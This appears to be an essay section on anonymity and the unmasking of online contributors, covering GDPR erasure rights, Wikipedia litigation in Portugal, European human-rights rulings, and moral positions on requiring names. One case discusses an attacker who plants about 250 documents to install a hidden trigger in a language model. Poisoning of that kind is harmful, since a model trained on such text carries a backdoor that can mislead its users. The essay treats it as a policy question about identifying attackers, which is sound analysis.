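### Data protection and human rights in Europe

Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organization to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the organization no longer needs the data or has no lawful reason to keep it. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. An AI company usually claims a "legitimate interest" in using text from the web. A contributor can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The right to erasure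 does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information, among other exceptions.

Data that no longer identifies anyone falls outside the GDPR. Removing names is not enough, because the test considers every means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking cost into account. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with coded names can be personal for an organization that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An AI company might rely on this ruling if it received forum posts with usernames replaced by random numbers. But Lermen and colleagues identified people from such posts for a few dollars each, which weakens that argument. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting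 that data from it is insignificant.

People can also use data protection law against contributors. A businessman asked a Portuguese court to remove Wikipedia's articles about him and to identify the people who wrote them. He lost at first, but won part of his appeal in 2023. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Portugal / Court of Appeal of Lisbon / Judgement 12234/21.0T8LSB.L1-7*, the appeal court held that Wikipedia and its editors shared responsibility for processing his personal data. Portuguese law eases the rules only for journalists with a professional title. The editors could not benefit from this because they were pseudonymous and nobody knew whether they had one.

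The court ordered Wikipedia to delete several passages and identify everyone who had added them, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay. *Court order snips out part of Wikipedia article* (JPxG, Bri and Soni, 2025) reports that in August 2025, while appealing to the European Court of Human Rights, the Foundation handed over the IP and email addresses of eight editors. The Foundation normally deletes IP addresses after 90 days, so it had presumably kept these because of the lawsuit.

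The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, set a standard for demanding a contributor's identity in *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft mbH v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021). Two Austrian politicians and a party wanted the names of people who had insulted them in comments on a newspaper's website. One comment called corrupt politicians an obscene name, and another accused the party of reviving Nazism. Austria's Supreme Court ordered the newspaper to disclose the names because the comments were possibly defamatory.

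The European Court found that this violated freedom of expression. It said that nobody has an absolute right to anonymity, but that a court must weigh anonymity against the other interests before lifting it, especially in political debate. A preliminary look at the evidence is enough, so this standard is less demanding than the one in *Cahill*. Judge Tim Eicke doubted that the newspaper had any right of its own at stake, since it had not edited the comments, but agreed that the Austrian courts had failed to balance the interests.

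According to the EU agency, the Lisbon court carefully balanced the businessman's privacy against the public's interest in the articles. The court did not separately consider the editors' interest in staying anonymous, and that omission may help the Foundation's appeal.

### Four moral positions

The law is only a partial guide to what people owe each other, and the legal disputes do not settle what a site should ask of its contributors in the first place.

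Some people would require legal names from everyone. The rule treats everyone alike and makes contributors answerable for their work whether or not they have attracted suspicion. It also helps people like Seigenthaler, who never agreed to Wikipedia's way of settling disputes and gained nothing when an account was blocked. The case is stronger with chatbots, because someone harmed by a false answer may have no page history to consult. The main objection is that giving a name is much riskier for some people than for others. Marshwren might lose nothing by signing an edit about a bridge, while an editor in Minsk could go to prison for one about the war in Ukraine. Disclosure also can't be undone for anyone who comes to regret it, since other people will have copied the names.

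Sanger would require real names only from people who hold power over others, and anyone who wanted to keep a pseudonym could decline the office. In *On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation*, he welcomes Congress's inquiry into government money that pays for biased editing, but he does not want to expose ordinary editors.

An incident in 2025 supports asking more of people who can see private data. The Arbitration Committee noticed that a Wikimedia Foundation employee had used the CheckUser tool on a large scale, and the Foundation admitted that the checks were excessive. It blamed human error, destroyed the data and promised to tell the Committee about any future use involving more than ten actions. The incident is weaker evidence for publishing names, because the arbitrators, most of whom use pseudonyms, discovered the problem from the tool's records, and the Foundation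 already knew who its employee was.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz defends pseudonyms in "Online Masquerade" (2019). She starts from the idea that speakers should face little risk for valuable speech and serious risk for abusive speech. Full anonymity lowers the risk of both kinds of speech, while requiring legal names raises it. Pseudonyms allow a middle course, because someone who keeps the same pseudonym has a reputation to lose. In one version of this view, somebody also keeps a record of the legal name and reveals it only in serious cases.

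The newspaper in the Austrian case works much like this. Readers must give their names and email addresses to comment, and the newspaper hides these from other readers and discloses them only when the law requires it. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the courts that can order disclosure and the security of the computers that store the identities. In this case, Austria's courts ordered disclosure without weighing what the commenters stood to lose. Cryptographic versions can split the secret between two organizations, but a government may be able to compel both to reveal their parts.

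Other people think that sites should collect no identities. Adams and Gabriele (2026), in *Anonymity is Important for Democracy — and It's Also at Risk*, argue that anonymity protects whistleblowers and dissidents from retaliation and makes readers judge a claim on its merits. Goldberg would reply that readers often can't do that without knowing something about the claim's source. The practical argument for collecting no identities is stronger. The site then has none for anyone to steal or subpoena, so contributors don't have to trust its managers, their successors or any government.

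The Foundation comes close to this position but keeps IP addresses for a while so CheckUsers can do their work. According to HaeB and Bri's article, it granted 22 of the 357 requests for user information it received between July 2019 and June 2025. But five requests it granted in the second half of 2023 affected 896 accounts, so a low number of disclosures does not mean few people lose their privacy.

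### Five questions to ask before demanding a name

The unmasking tests were written for lawsuits, but the reasoning behind them also applies to websites, legislators and AI companies. It suggests five questions:

1. **How serious is the harm?** *Dendrite* failed here. A false accusation of murder is serious, and an unflattering adjective is not.
2. **Is there evidence against this contributor?** Evidence that a group misbehaved, or that an article is biased, says little about one person.
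3. **Would a less exposing remedy do?** Editors may be able to correct the text, ban the account or require a paid editor to name the client.
4. **Who will receive the name?** A judge, an opponent in a lawsuit and the general public pose very different risks.
5. **What may they do with it?** A court can limit the use of a name to the case in hand and punish anyone who goes further.

American courts have addressed the first three questions more than the last two, because the name normally goes to the person who is suing. The compromise in Delhi shows why the recipient matters, since it let the lawsuit proceed while keeping the editors' names from ANI. The Heritage Foundation's plan to identify Wikipedia editors, which Moody fears others will copy, would fail the last two questions, because Heritage would have received the names itself and it never explained what it would do with them.

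### Five cases

Suppose a government runs forty accounts that add links to its propaganda sites. The harm could be serious, but the evidence is likely to be about the pattern of links rather than any particular account, and an honest editor might have added one of the links by mistake. Editors can remove the links and reject the sites without learning any names. A prosecutor with evidence against a specific account would have good reason to ask a court for its owner's identity, under an order that kept the name confidential. The House committee's request does not meet this standard, because it includes no evidence against any particular account and sets no limits on what the committee may do with the names.

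An undisclosed paid editor harms readers by deceiving them, though how seriously depends on the subject. The most useful thing to learn is usually who the client was. In 2013 Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered a large network of accounts connected with Wiki-PR, a company that sold editing services, and the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers ordered the company to stop. JPxG and colleagues report that the community had banned one of these accounts in 2012 and was still debating in August 2025 whether to let its owner return. A ban can therefore have lasting effects even if the editor's legal name is never disclosed. But if a drug company had paid someone to hide a dangerous side effect, a regulator might need that person as a witness, and a confidential order to identify them would be justified.

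A volunteer with strong views who cites sources should keep their anonymity. Holding an opinion is not a harm, and McIntyre was campaigning for one side when she handed out her leaflets. If the volunteer picks sources selectively, other editors can add what is missing, and administrators can restrict how much the volunteer edits on the subject. A false and damaging statement of fact could justify naming its author, but the person it harmed should first have to produce evidence, which the Delhi court did not require.

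A poisoning attempt is harder to judge, because someone who plants 250 documents to install a trigger in a model may intend serious harm or may be a student testing a published experiment. The documents are good evidence against the account that posted them. The developer doesn't need a name, because removing the documents protects the next model, and a model already trained on them needs repair whether or not the attacker is identified. Police would need a name to prosecute, but developers often train on text that is months or years old, so the site may have deleted the IP addresses by the time the attack is discovered. This is the strongest argument for holding identity in reserve, because a stored name would still be available.

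An AI company that receives a request to remove a contributor's writing needs to know that the request is genuine, even though the contributor is not accused of anything. Otherwise, anyone could have Marshwren's work deleted. Under the GDPR, the company may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. If it can't identify people in its data, it need not search for them unless they supply information that makes this possible. Marshwren can supply that information from the account itself. If the company insisted on a passport, it would learn the name behind the posts it was asked to remove.

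### Where the positions disagree

Each position leads to a different outcome in these cases:

| Case | Legal names for all | Names for those with power | Identity in reserve | No identity collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State campaign | Names are public but may be false | Names only of officeholders | Investigators with evidence can get a name | Editors remove links and block accounts |
| Undisclosed paid editor | Anyone can look for the employer | Name public only if the editor holds office | A regulator or court can get the name | The site demands the client's name or bans the account |
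| Volunteer with strong views | Name is public | Name public only if the volunteer holds office | Name stays secret | No name exists |
| Poisoning attempt | Name is public but may be false | Usually no name | Police can get the name | Developers remove the text |
| Removal request | Legal name proves the claim | Control of the account proves it | Control of the account proves it | Control of the account proves it |

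People disagree most clearly about the volunteer with strong views. Only a rule requiring everyone to give their legal name exposes someone who has done nothing wrong, and its supporters must argue that the general benefit justifies this. Sanger's rule would identify the volunteer only after a promotion to arbitrator or CheckUser, when other editors would have a better claim to know about possible conflicts of interest.

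Supporters of a reserve and supporters of collecting nothing agree about that volunteer. They disagree about poisoners, some paid editors and people who defame others, whom a site without stored identities may never find, and about what must be given up to find them. To have Brian Chase's name available for Seigenthaler, a site would also have to store the names of BLN and the editor in Minsk, before anyone knew which of them would do harm. The Foundation's record can't show how often such a file would be misused, because governments and litigants have less reason to ask for names that they know a site does not have.
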